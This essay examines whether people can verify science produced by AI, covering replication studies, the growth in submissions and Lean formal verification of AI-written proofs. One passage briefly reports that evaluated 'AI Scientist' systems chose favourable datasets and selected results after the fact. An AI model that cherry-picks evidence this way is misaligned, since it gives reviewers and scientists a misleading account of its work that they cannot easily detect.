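# Can people still check science produced by AI that outperforms them?

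## How does science find its errors, and who does the checking?

Scientists publish many results that turn out to be wrong. Science corrects them because other people can referee the papers, rerun the calculations, repeat the experiments or work through the proofs. These are all forms of verification, which means any activity that tests whether a stated result is correct, whoever or whatever carries it out. Until recently, the people who verified results had about the same abilities as the people who produced them and worked at about the same speed.

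AI systems now prove theorems, analyse data and plan experiments, and they work fast. Some are superhuman in a particular domain, meaning they outperform every human expert in it, though they may be poor at other things. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) calls the distance between what science produces and what people can verify the "verification gap", and argues that it was already wide before AI agents arrived. There is good evidence for this. A fair judgement of how well science is checked now has to compare it with the patchy checking people did before AI.

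### Five kinds of checking

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who read it and advise whether to publish. According to Mo, *Nature* made outside refereeing mandatory only in 1973. Referees can notice a missing control group or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence, but they usually work from the text, so they normally miss coding errors and invented numbers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) gives some idea of how many errors get past review. For that study, 67 independent teams re-examined 64 articles that *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, published in 2024 and 2025. The teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most of the flagged articles had only minor problems, but roughly a quarter of the whole sample had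 a problem that could affect an estimate, its statistical significance or its interpretation.

Those teams were doing reproduction, which means running the same analysis on the same data or code to see whether the result is the same. The usual reference for the term is the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). An analyst who reruns a script and gets an average of 4.1 where the paper has 4.7 has found a mistake with little effort. But if somebody recorded the data wrongly or made them up, the rerun will return the same wrong number. A robustness check keeps the data and varies the analysis. SCORE, a large programme on the credibility of social science funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, gave each of 100 papers to at least five analysts who made their own choices. In the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings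 on Research Credibility* (2026), the organisers report that 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave an effect of nearly the same size.

Replication means testing a claim again with new data or a new experiment. It can expose a fluke that would pass every reproduction. It does not reveal why two results differ, and people can always argue over whether the second study tested the same thing. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. It is unclear whether a replication now should use Obama, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in.

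Mathematicians check a proof by confirming that every step follows from the steps before it. For example, they can find the error in this false proof that 2 = 1. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) from both sides gives a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. The cancelling is invalid because a − b is zero, and a reader can reject the proof from the text alone. But checking the steps can't show whether the theorem as written states what its author meant.

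The slowest test of a result is later use. If the result is wrong, something that other people build on it may fail. A biologist who orders a primer (a short piece of DNA that marks where a copying reaction should start) from a published sequence and gets no signal has found an error without looking for one. Such errors do occur. When the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated dozens of published experiments, it let its laboratories correct wrong primer sequences in the original methods (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 2026). But users notice only errors in the results their own work depends on, and someone who cites a finding in an introduction may never rely on it.

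A paper can pass some of these checks and fail others. Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002) reports an experiment in which 60 people each proofread three documents. Those with evenly spaced deadlines did much better than those who set their own or had one deadline at the end. The article passed peer review, entered university courses and gathered more than 2,100 citations. Then a replication failed. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) examined data files that one of the replicators had received by email in 2006. They reproduced all nine averages in the figure showing the main results, but concluded from patterns in the files that somebody had tampered with the data. This is their own assessment, and Ariely had earlier objected that the files might not be the actual data. Both he and Wertenbroch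 had asked the journal to retract the article, and the process was still under way at the end of August 2026.

### What a check needs

A check works only if the checker is competent, has enough time, can access what must be examined, and is independent of the source of the result. Suppose a trial team reports that a new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, but its script counts some patients twice. A journal asks a statistician to check the figure.

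If the checker has one evening for a job that needs a week, she reads the tables and never gets to the script. If she has the week but doesn't know how clinics measure blood pressure, she may find the double counting but miss that nurses used a different cuff on each group. If the company keeps the patient records to itself, she can do little more than confirm that the percentages add up. And if the team gives her a cleaned dataset that already contains the duplicates, she will work carefully and honestly and still arrive at 8 points. Independence therefore requires more than having no financial interest, because a checker who relies on the team's materials can repeat the team's mistakes.

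Among the things that checking depends on, access to data and code has been measured best. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and could get the authors' data for only 24%. Where authors had shared both data and code, 77% of the papers tested reproduced precisely, according to the Center for Open Science's summary. Where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, 11% did. Sharing only the final dataset still leaves the earlier steps hard to check. In the *Psychological Science* project, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio report full reproduction for 58.2% of articles when teams started from the authors' final dataset and 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because the undocumented decisions were made while cleaning the data and choosing exclusions.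 Some of these differences may reflect the authors more than the sharing, since people who keep tidy files are probably more careful in general. Requiring authors to share does seem to help. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, tested 110 articles from journals that require data and code, and more than 85% of the claims reproduced.

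Access to the finished paper may not be enough to check research done by an AI system. Mo cites an evaluation of two open-source "AI Scientist" systems, programs that run a study from idea to manuscript. The evaluators found faults such as choosing favourable datasets and selecting results after the fact. A reader of the paper alone could easily miss these faults, and the evaluators needed the logs and code of the whole run to find them.

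Competence is harder to measure, but the Brazilian project provides some evidence about it. Its laboratories, which were similar to those that had run the original experiments, completed 143 replications. A committee then excluded 53 of them for faults such as departures from the protocol, samples that were too small and poor documentation. The organisers also took unusual care to keep the checks independent. They gave each laboratory a protocol without the original paper or its results, and the committee judged each replication before seeing its result.

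### Unchecked, too late to check, and uncheckable

People often confuse three situations that call for different remedies. In the most common one, nobody has checked the finding. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) searched for replications of 89 studies of medical treatments, each with more than 2,000 citations. They found a replication of at least comparable strength for 24. Their criteria were strict and excluded smaller replications, but these studies are among the most influential in medicine. Across all disciplines, FORRT's searchable atlas, *Has this study been replicated?*, lists a little over 4,700 findings with a recorded replication or reproduction attempt. The atlas is incomplete, but that is still a very small number compared with the size of the literature. Many of the findings it doesn't list would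 be easy enough to test if somebody funded the work.

In other cases a check is possible but nobody can finish it before people have to act. The Brazilian project began in 2018 with experiments from papers published between 1998 and 2017. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* announced the plans and gave 2021 as the expected date for results, but they came out in July 2026, after a pandemic. Anyone who needed to know in 2019 whether one of those experiments was sound had to decide without the results. AI agents can cause the same problem over a shorter period, since an agent may run unattended for weeks and produce more work than a scientist has time to review.

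Some results can't be checked by anyone, sometimes because the materials are gone. If an old paper's data have been lost, nobody can reproduce its results, although somebody may still attempt a replication. It's also possible that the materials are all there but no person can follow them, however long they take. Mo warns of experimental results that no person can verify, but most of the examples concern missing records and speed, which better logging and more reviewers would ease. A result that an expert can't check even with complete records and unlimited time is a harder problem, and past science offers the least preparation for it.

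### How well people checked before AI

In the early 2010s, psychologists and biomedical researchers began to find that well-known results failed when others repeated the studies. This became known as the replication crisis. Its best-known figures come from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. By the usual convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals.

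The newest large test is the replication arm of SCORE, in which Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. The median correlation, which measures the strength of a relation from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. No discipline did clearly better than the rest.

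Many of the published effects probably exist but are much smaller than the papers reported, so it would be a mistake to conclude that half of social science is false. The team picked only positive results to repeat, and results picked for being positive tend to shrink on a second try even if nobody did anything wrong. A replication can also fail through its own faults. The replication rate also depends heavily on what counts as success, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such criteria on simulated studies of realistic size and found that one original and one replication often provide too little information for a definite answer. Pooling each SCORE original with its replication, and correcting for bias in the original, gave evidence of some effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, with effect sizes closer to the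 replication's.

Laboratory biology looks no better. For the 45 Brazilian experiments with at least one valid replication, success rates ranged from 20% to 44% across five criteria, and 41 of the 45 effects were smaller when replicated. Measurements in the replications varied more than the organisers had planned for, which lowered some of these rates. Highly cited clinical research did far better. Of the 24 studies for which da Costa and colleagues found a replication, 20 held up, with no sign that effects were generally inflated. These studies were few and highly selected, mostly large randomised trials in leading journals. One plausible reason they did better is that trial researchers do more checking beforehand, by registering their protocols and following reporting rules.

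Experts often had a fair idea of which findings were weak, but journals had published them anyway. In SCORE, groups that forecast replication outcomes were correct about three-quarters of the time.

### Why checking costs more in some fields than in others

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that science used the effort of producing papers as a filter. Writing a plausible paper took expertise and a lot of labour, which limited the number of worthless ones. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce, but the work of checking them has not fallen nearly as much.

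According to Ma, most of the effort of checking a paper goes into establishing whether the evidence supports its claims. A referee can often form a first opinion on whether a claim is new or important from the abstract and a figure, but judging the evidence takes far longer. Authors have in mind something like a network, in which each claim depends on certain evidence and assumptions, but they present it as readable prose. Each new checker then has to reconstruct the network from that prose.

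How much easier it is to check a result than to find it depends on the field. Some problems in computing are much harder to solve than to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and the difference becomes enormous with numbers hundreds of digits long. A mathematical proof is usually quicker to read than to find, though a long one can still occupy an expert for months. In mathematics it also doesn't matter where an idea came from. Mo describes a collaboration on knot theory in which DeepMind's neural networks picked out patterns and mathematicians then proved the theorems that the patterns suggested, so nobody had to understand the networks to accept the proofs.

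The effort needed to check a data analysis depends on whether its authors shared their data and code. When both were available, Miske and colleagues could reproduce about three in five papers with little more effort than running the code. Without them, analysts had to prepare the data and write the analysis again.

Laboratory scientists have no such shortcut, since repeating an experiment takes the same animals, reagents and weeks of work as the original. The Brazilian project involved 213 researchers in 56 laboratories, according to the Einstein Foundation (2025), which gave it an award. Even one early grant, of about US$275,000, comes to some US$3,000 for each of the 90 replications that passed validation, although the organisers had already excluded any experiment that looked likely to cost more than about US$1,300 to repeat.

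In clinical research, checking a result can cost more than the original trial, because a convincing second trial needs at least as many patients and may have to follow them for years. Once a treatment appears to save lives, doctors also become reluctant to withhold it from half the patients in a new trial. Consistent with this, 17 of the 81 randomised trials in da Costa and colleagues' sample had a replication. All seven phase 1 trials, the small early tests of a new drug, had one, but companies have to run larger trials anyway to sell the drug.

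Ma expects better AI to widen the imbalance even if it also makes better checkers, because one improved generator can produce any number of papers, while somebody has to apply the checker to each paper separately. That seems too pessimistic for fields in which a computer can do the whole check, since another run takes almost no effort. It is more convincing for the laboratory and the clinic, where better software doesn't make cells grow or patients recover any faster. In any field, the resources needed for checking equal the number of results multiplied by what each check requires, and Ma's point is that the filter holds only while the field's researchers can supply those resources.

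## Is checking falling behind the production of results?

AI can increase both the number of results and the work each check takes. Nobody has measured the need and capacity for checking across all of science, so the evidence comes from surveys of researchers, counts of submitted papers and individual cases. This evidence suggests that AI has sped up ideas, analysis and writing much more than experiments, and that the shortfall in checking differs a lot between fields.

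### Where work is piling up

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied how scientists use AI. They analysed about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised models for jobs such as predicting protein structures, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Google, its laboratory Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collaborated on the study. Only some of the 15 million interactions concern science. The full set came from users of all kinds over two weeks in April, according to Axios' *Google* (2026), and the team used automatic classifiers to pick out the scientific work.

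Researchers in the survey said that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. Among those who saved any time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, adds that researchers in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking.

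These are respondents' own estimates, and the team recruited through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. Google also sells AI to scientists, so the time savings should be treated with caution. It has less obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog, although Google DeepMind's essay on the subject, *Conjecture Machines* (2026), calls for more public investment in laboratories that could test AI-generated ideas.

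*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the study doesn't measure how much they checked in total.

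A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody has yet presented them as findings and so they mislead no one. In laboratory science, somebody has to run an experiment to get a result, so slow experiments limit the production of results as well as the checking. In computational research, an AI system can take a project from start to finished paper, so the number of results that need checking can grow much faster.

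### The pace of cells, reactions and patients

AI has advanced fastest where tests cost almost nothing. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, a computer can often test a candidate solution as soon as it has generated one. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and only partly settles the question. With immediate results, an AI system can try thousands of candidates and keep the best, but it learns much less from a few noisy results that arrive months later.

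Robots can take over some laboratory work, for now mostly in chemistry, but Google DeepMind notes that cell lines still need time to grow and reactions to finish. Suppose an experiment takes two days of handling and three weeks of cell growth. A robot that did the handling instantly would shorten it from 23 days to 21. The laboratory could test a hundred separate ideas at once by running a hundred cultures side by side, but five experiments that each depend on the previous result would still take 15 weeks. Clinical trials are slower still, since doctors may have to follow patients for years.

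Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates based on his own reading and experience. He also used Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, to choose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

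This is the developer's account of its own product, and five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better. If two of the five work and both lists were chosen at random, both effective drugs would be on the AI's list 3 times in 10. The case is better evidence that the cell tests were necessary, since an expert with decades of experience had good reasons for choosing two drugs that then did nothing. Doctors would still have to try the drugs that passed the cell tests in patients.

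The same system took two days to rank five explanations of how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. The top-ranked explanation was the unpublished conclusion that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade establishing. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Anyone else would have had five plausible hypotheses and no experimental results to choose between them. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short.

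AI sometimes finds something before anyone knows what it does. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. The agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). A resemblance to known enzymes suggests what new ones might do, but biologists have to make the proteins and observe what they do to find out. It is also unclear how much of the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of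 Copenhagen, told CNN that it was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying.

### How fast the tested share can fall

Suppose a field makes 1,000 claims a year and can test 100 of them. The number of claims then doubles every year, while the number it can test grows by 10%.

| Year | New claims | Claims tested | Share tested |
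|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 121 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 133 | 1.7% |

The share of claims tested each year is the previous year's share multiplied by 1.1/2, or 0.55. After three years the field tests a third more claims than it did at the start, but the number it leaves untested each year has risen from 900 to nearly 7,900.

The outcome depends heavily on the growth rates, which vary in practice. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that yearly growth has reached about 60% at ICLR, another large AI conference, but submissions there were rising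 quickly before researchers had AI coding agents.

The increase is less steep in economics. Goldsmith-Pinkham estimates that between a quarter and a half of working papers in the summer of 2026 contained AI writing. The number of working papers has grown substantially but unevenly, and submissions to journals and conferences have risen less sharply. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by 42% over about two years, or roughly 19% a year. At that rate, the share tested in the example would fall from 10% to about 8% in three years, instead of to under 2%.

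Reviewing capacity can also grow by more than 10% a year. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, so submissions per member fell from about one and a half to about one. But at least two-thirds of those people can't have served the year before, and Verma notes that early-career researchers already do much of the reviewing. AAAI may therefore have too few experienced reviewers.

Mo makes a far more dramatic forecast, that the verification gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The forecast is based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability had been doubling every seven months, and more recently every four. Five years would allow eight full doublings at the slower rate (2⁸ = 256) and fifteen at the faster one (2¹⁵ = 32,768). Mo also assumes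 that people's capacity to check stays constant.

The arithmetic is right, but task length is a poor measure of how much there is to check. METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person. An agent that advances from one-hour tasks to 250-hour tasks doesn't necessarily produce 250 times as many results. It may produce one larger result, and at 50% reliability half of its attempts fail. The number of results depends on how many agents people run, how much they can spend on computing and, in much of science, how many experiments they can do. The forecast could also be too low, because people can run thousands of copies of an agent without any increase in task length.

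Checking capacity isn't constant either. AAAI's committee grew, and authors now have tools that find some errors before reviewers have to. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that, at one conference, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix.

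Submission counts suggest less extreme growth. At their current growth rates, submissions to AAAI, ICLR and *Organization Science* would double every one to four years. Over five years, that would increase output about 2-fold to 32-fold. Submissions measure volume, but they are an imperfect measure of results, and such rates may not last. Even at the low end, a field that could barely check its papers before would need more than twice the capacity.

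### What the extra papers are like

A field can check the same share of its papers as before and still get worse results if the papers are worse. Suppose referees accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 1,000 claims arrive and half are true, the referees accept 450 true claims and 100 false ones, so 82% of what they accept is true. If only a tenth are true, they accept 90 true claims and 180 false ones, so 33% of what they accept is true.

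The referees are as careful as before. Their acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/20, or 4.5, whatever the odds were beforehand. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, or 82%, but odds of 1 to 9 become only 1 to 2. To get back to 82%, the referees would have to accept about 2% of false claims instead of 20%. If Ma is right that the effort of writing a paper used to keep many worthless ones away, making papers easy to write could lower the share of accepted claims that are true, even if peer review stayed as good as it was.

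Nobody knows what share of submitted claims is true, now or before AI, but Gartenberg and colleagues were unusually well placed to judge the quality of submissions. As *Organization Science*'s AI task force, they examined all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, including the many the journal rejected. They estimated how much of the writing came from AI by running the abstracts through a detection program called Pangram. The rise in AI writing accounted for nearly all of the growth in submissions.

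After the release of ChatGPT, the journal's editors rejected 43.7% of the papers with little or no AI writing before peer review, compared with 69.6% of those whose abstracts were mostly AI-written. They invited revisions for 11.9% of the first group and 3.2% of the second. Papers with a Pangram score between 15% and 30%, which suggests light use of AI, did about as well as those with almost none. Papers scoring between 30% and 70% did much worse. Editors rejected 56.8% of them before peer review and invited revisions for 5.6%.

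The poor record of AI-written papers may largely reflect who submits them rather than any effect of AI on their work. When the task force compared papers by the same author, the amount of AI writing no longer had a significant effect on the editors' decisions. Incentives also seem to matter. Business schools that had earlier responded strongly to a ranking based on publication counts increased their AI-assisted submissions more than comparable schools did. Editors also reject papers for being unimportant or unsuitable, so these rates don't measure how many claims are false. Editors have to read the papers whether the fault lies with the tool or its users. Few of the mostly AI-written papers have got through so far, but the task force considers the burden on editors unsustainable.

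Some authors don't seem to understand what they submit. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites author interviews about ten submissions that ICLR had rejected without review. Only one group answered all the questions about its own paper, and the others struggled or never completed an interview. Rejected papers are not a typical sample, but authors who can't explain a paper have presumably not checked it.

Papers by AI systems can also take more work to check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process, mostly in AI research. The developers of 83% of the systems had released the code, but only 38% had released the records of a run, or the seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), needed to reproduce it.

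### Choosing what to check

One can accept all this and still argue that a falling share of tested claims does no harm as long as scientists test the right ones. Most claims never had a check beyond peer review, and many never needed one because nobody relied on them. DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted about 200 million protein structures. Nobody could confirm them all in a laboratory, but that isn't necessary, because a biologist whose work depends on one structure can test that one.

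Sampling theory gives this reply some support. A field that tests 100 claims chosen at random can estimate its error rate to within about 10 percentage points, whether it produced 1,000 claims that year or 8,000. It can therefore track its overall reliability without testing a fixed share of its claims. But the sample doesn't identify the errors among the untested claims. If 30 of the 100 fail a reliable test, roughly 2,400 of the 8,000 claims are wrong, and a reader knows only that any given untested claim has about a 30% chance of being wrong.

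To do better than testing a random sample of claims, somebody has to judge how likely each claim is to be wrong, how much depends on it, how much a test would cost, and how conclusive the test would be. Suppose claim A has a 10% chance of being false, and 100 laboratories are each about to spend a month building on it. Claim B has a 60% chance of being false, but nobody plans to use it. Leaving A untested would waste an average of 10 laboratory-months, while leaving B untested would waste none for now. It makes sense to test A first, even though it is more likely to be true.

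The SCORE forecasters showed that people have some ability to spot claims that are likely to fail. But they were judging papers from before ChatGPT, and may have relied on clues that disappear when AI can make a weak study read like a strong one.

AI systems could help rank claims, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true research ideas were that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading AI models agreed only weakly with these ratings. A smaller model that Evans trained on the ratings matched them considerably better, agreeing with the scientists about as closely as human reviewers agree with each other. But the ratings were opinions, not experimental results. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their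 own, and a model trained on their ratings could learn the same preference.

It is also hard to know in advance how much will depend on a claim. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google study, told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but that somebody has to decide how to trade these off. An expensive and uncertain test could matter far more than an easy one that settles a minor point. About half of the researchers in the survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and a ranking that favours easily tested hypotheses could strengthen that tendency.

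Mo proposes dividing the work into tiers. Software would check everything for consistency and basic statistical errors, people would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and high-stakes claims would get a full human review. This is a sensible use of limited time, but how well it works depends heavily on who or what assigns claims to the tiers.

Choosing which claims to test can go badly wrong if the choice relies on scores from the system that produced them. Mo imagines an AI system that suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, 1% of which, or 100, exploit quirks in the dataset instead of real biology. A laboratory that can test only 100 variants would choose those with the highest predicted scores, which may be high because of the quirks. In the worst case, all 100 tests would go to variants that could not work. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each prediction,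 which helps biologists decide what to test, but Mo cites a study that found errors even in high-confidence predictions. A laboratory can limit this risk by using evidence from outside the system to choose most of its tests and keeping a few for candidates that the system ranked low.

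## If a computer has checked a proof, what is left for people to check?

A laboratory has to choose which of an AI system's ideas to test, because every test takes time and materials. Mathematicians can avoid much of this problem. If somebody writes a proof in a suitable form, a computer can check that every step follows from stated axioms and definitions, however long the proof is. This is called formal verification, and the software for it is called a proof assistant. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

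Until recently, formal verification took far too much work for ordinary research. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. AI systems can now do this work quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As formal proofs become common, the parts of the check that a computer can't do matter more.

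### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose somebody wants to use Lean to verify that the sum of two even numbers is even. The Lean file needs a definition of "even", for example that a number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. It also needs the statement that if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The proof takes any two even numbers, m = 2a and n = 2b, and has to show that m + n is twice some whole number. That number is a + b, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

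A person or an AI system usually writes the proof as a series of short commands, such as to simplify an expression or split the argument into cases. Lean expands these commands into a proof with every step spelled out and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against Lean's rules of logic. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as an ordinary programming language checks that nobody has put a word where a number should be.

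The kernel's check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. An AI system may have tried a million bad ideas first, or used a command with a bug in it, but the kernel still checks every step of the final proof. Mathematicians can therefore accept formal proofs from systems whose reasoning they would not otherwise trust.

But the kernel can't check whether a definition is the one people had in mind. If the file defined "even" as "equal to 3k for some k", Lean would accept the same proof with 3 in place of 2 and correctly report that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even". According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement.

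To reduce this risk, mathematicians share definitions through Mathlib, a library with more than 700 contributors. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Experts review what goes into it, so readers have much less to check when a statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

### Does the code state the right theorem?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), he proposes four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reprints his headings for these questions.

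Buzzard illustrates the question about the statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He gives a short piece of Lean code that defines "FermatsLastTheorem" as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code compiles anyway, because Lean checks only that the statement is well formed. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's code proves, which avoids the problem by also assuming that a, b and c are greater than 0.

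Buzzard's misstatement would do little harm, since nobody could prove it unless Lean itself had a bug. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally added the assumption that c is smaller than a, aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, so the equation could never hold. Lean would then accept a proof of a few lines under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem, and only a person who read the statement would notice.

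The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a minute to read because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of Lean from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. According to Buzzard, around 5,600 of these lines are crucial because they contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

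People can therefore ignore about 98% of the code when they check the statement, but the remaining 5,600 lines would still fill more than 100 printed pages. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for some kinds of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But if a definition were loose enough to cover every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still go through. Human readers would therefore do best to look for definitions that are too broad, since the proof is already evidence against ones that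 are too narrow.

Some statements need even more supporting code. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. Buzzard estimates that around 45% came with some Lean code, although he also counts 290 theorems with code, which would be about 40%. For around 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript is supposed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself.

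OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. A reader who saw Lean code beside one of these papers could still easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result. OpenAI has also withdrawn three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A kernel is good at catching such errors, so the withdrawals support the case for formal verification, which more than half of the manuscripts lacked.

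Somebody who already understands the mathematics can quickly learn to compare a Lean statement with a paper. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that roughly 10 hours of classes were enough to check confidently that Lean versions of Taylor's own papers were correct. Taylor also reports probably being the worst student in the class. But authors know exactly what their theorems are supposed to say, so a referee new to the paper would need longer.

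### Does the code compile, and does it prove what it seems to prove?

Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process all its files and pass the proofs to the kernel. An ordinary computer can usually do this for a typical paper. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the code was over 13.4 million lines long and compiled successfully, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

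The statement was easy to check in this case, but Buzzard could test the proof only because its producer lent him a computer. This makes the check only slightly less independent, because the code is public and anyone with a similar machine can repeat the test.

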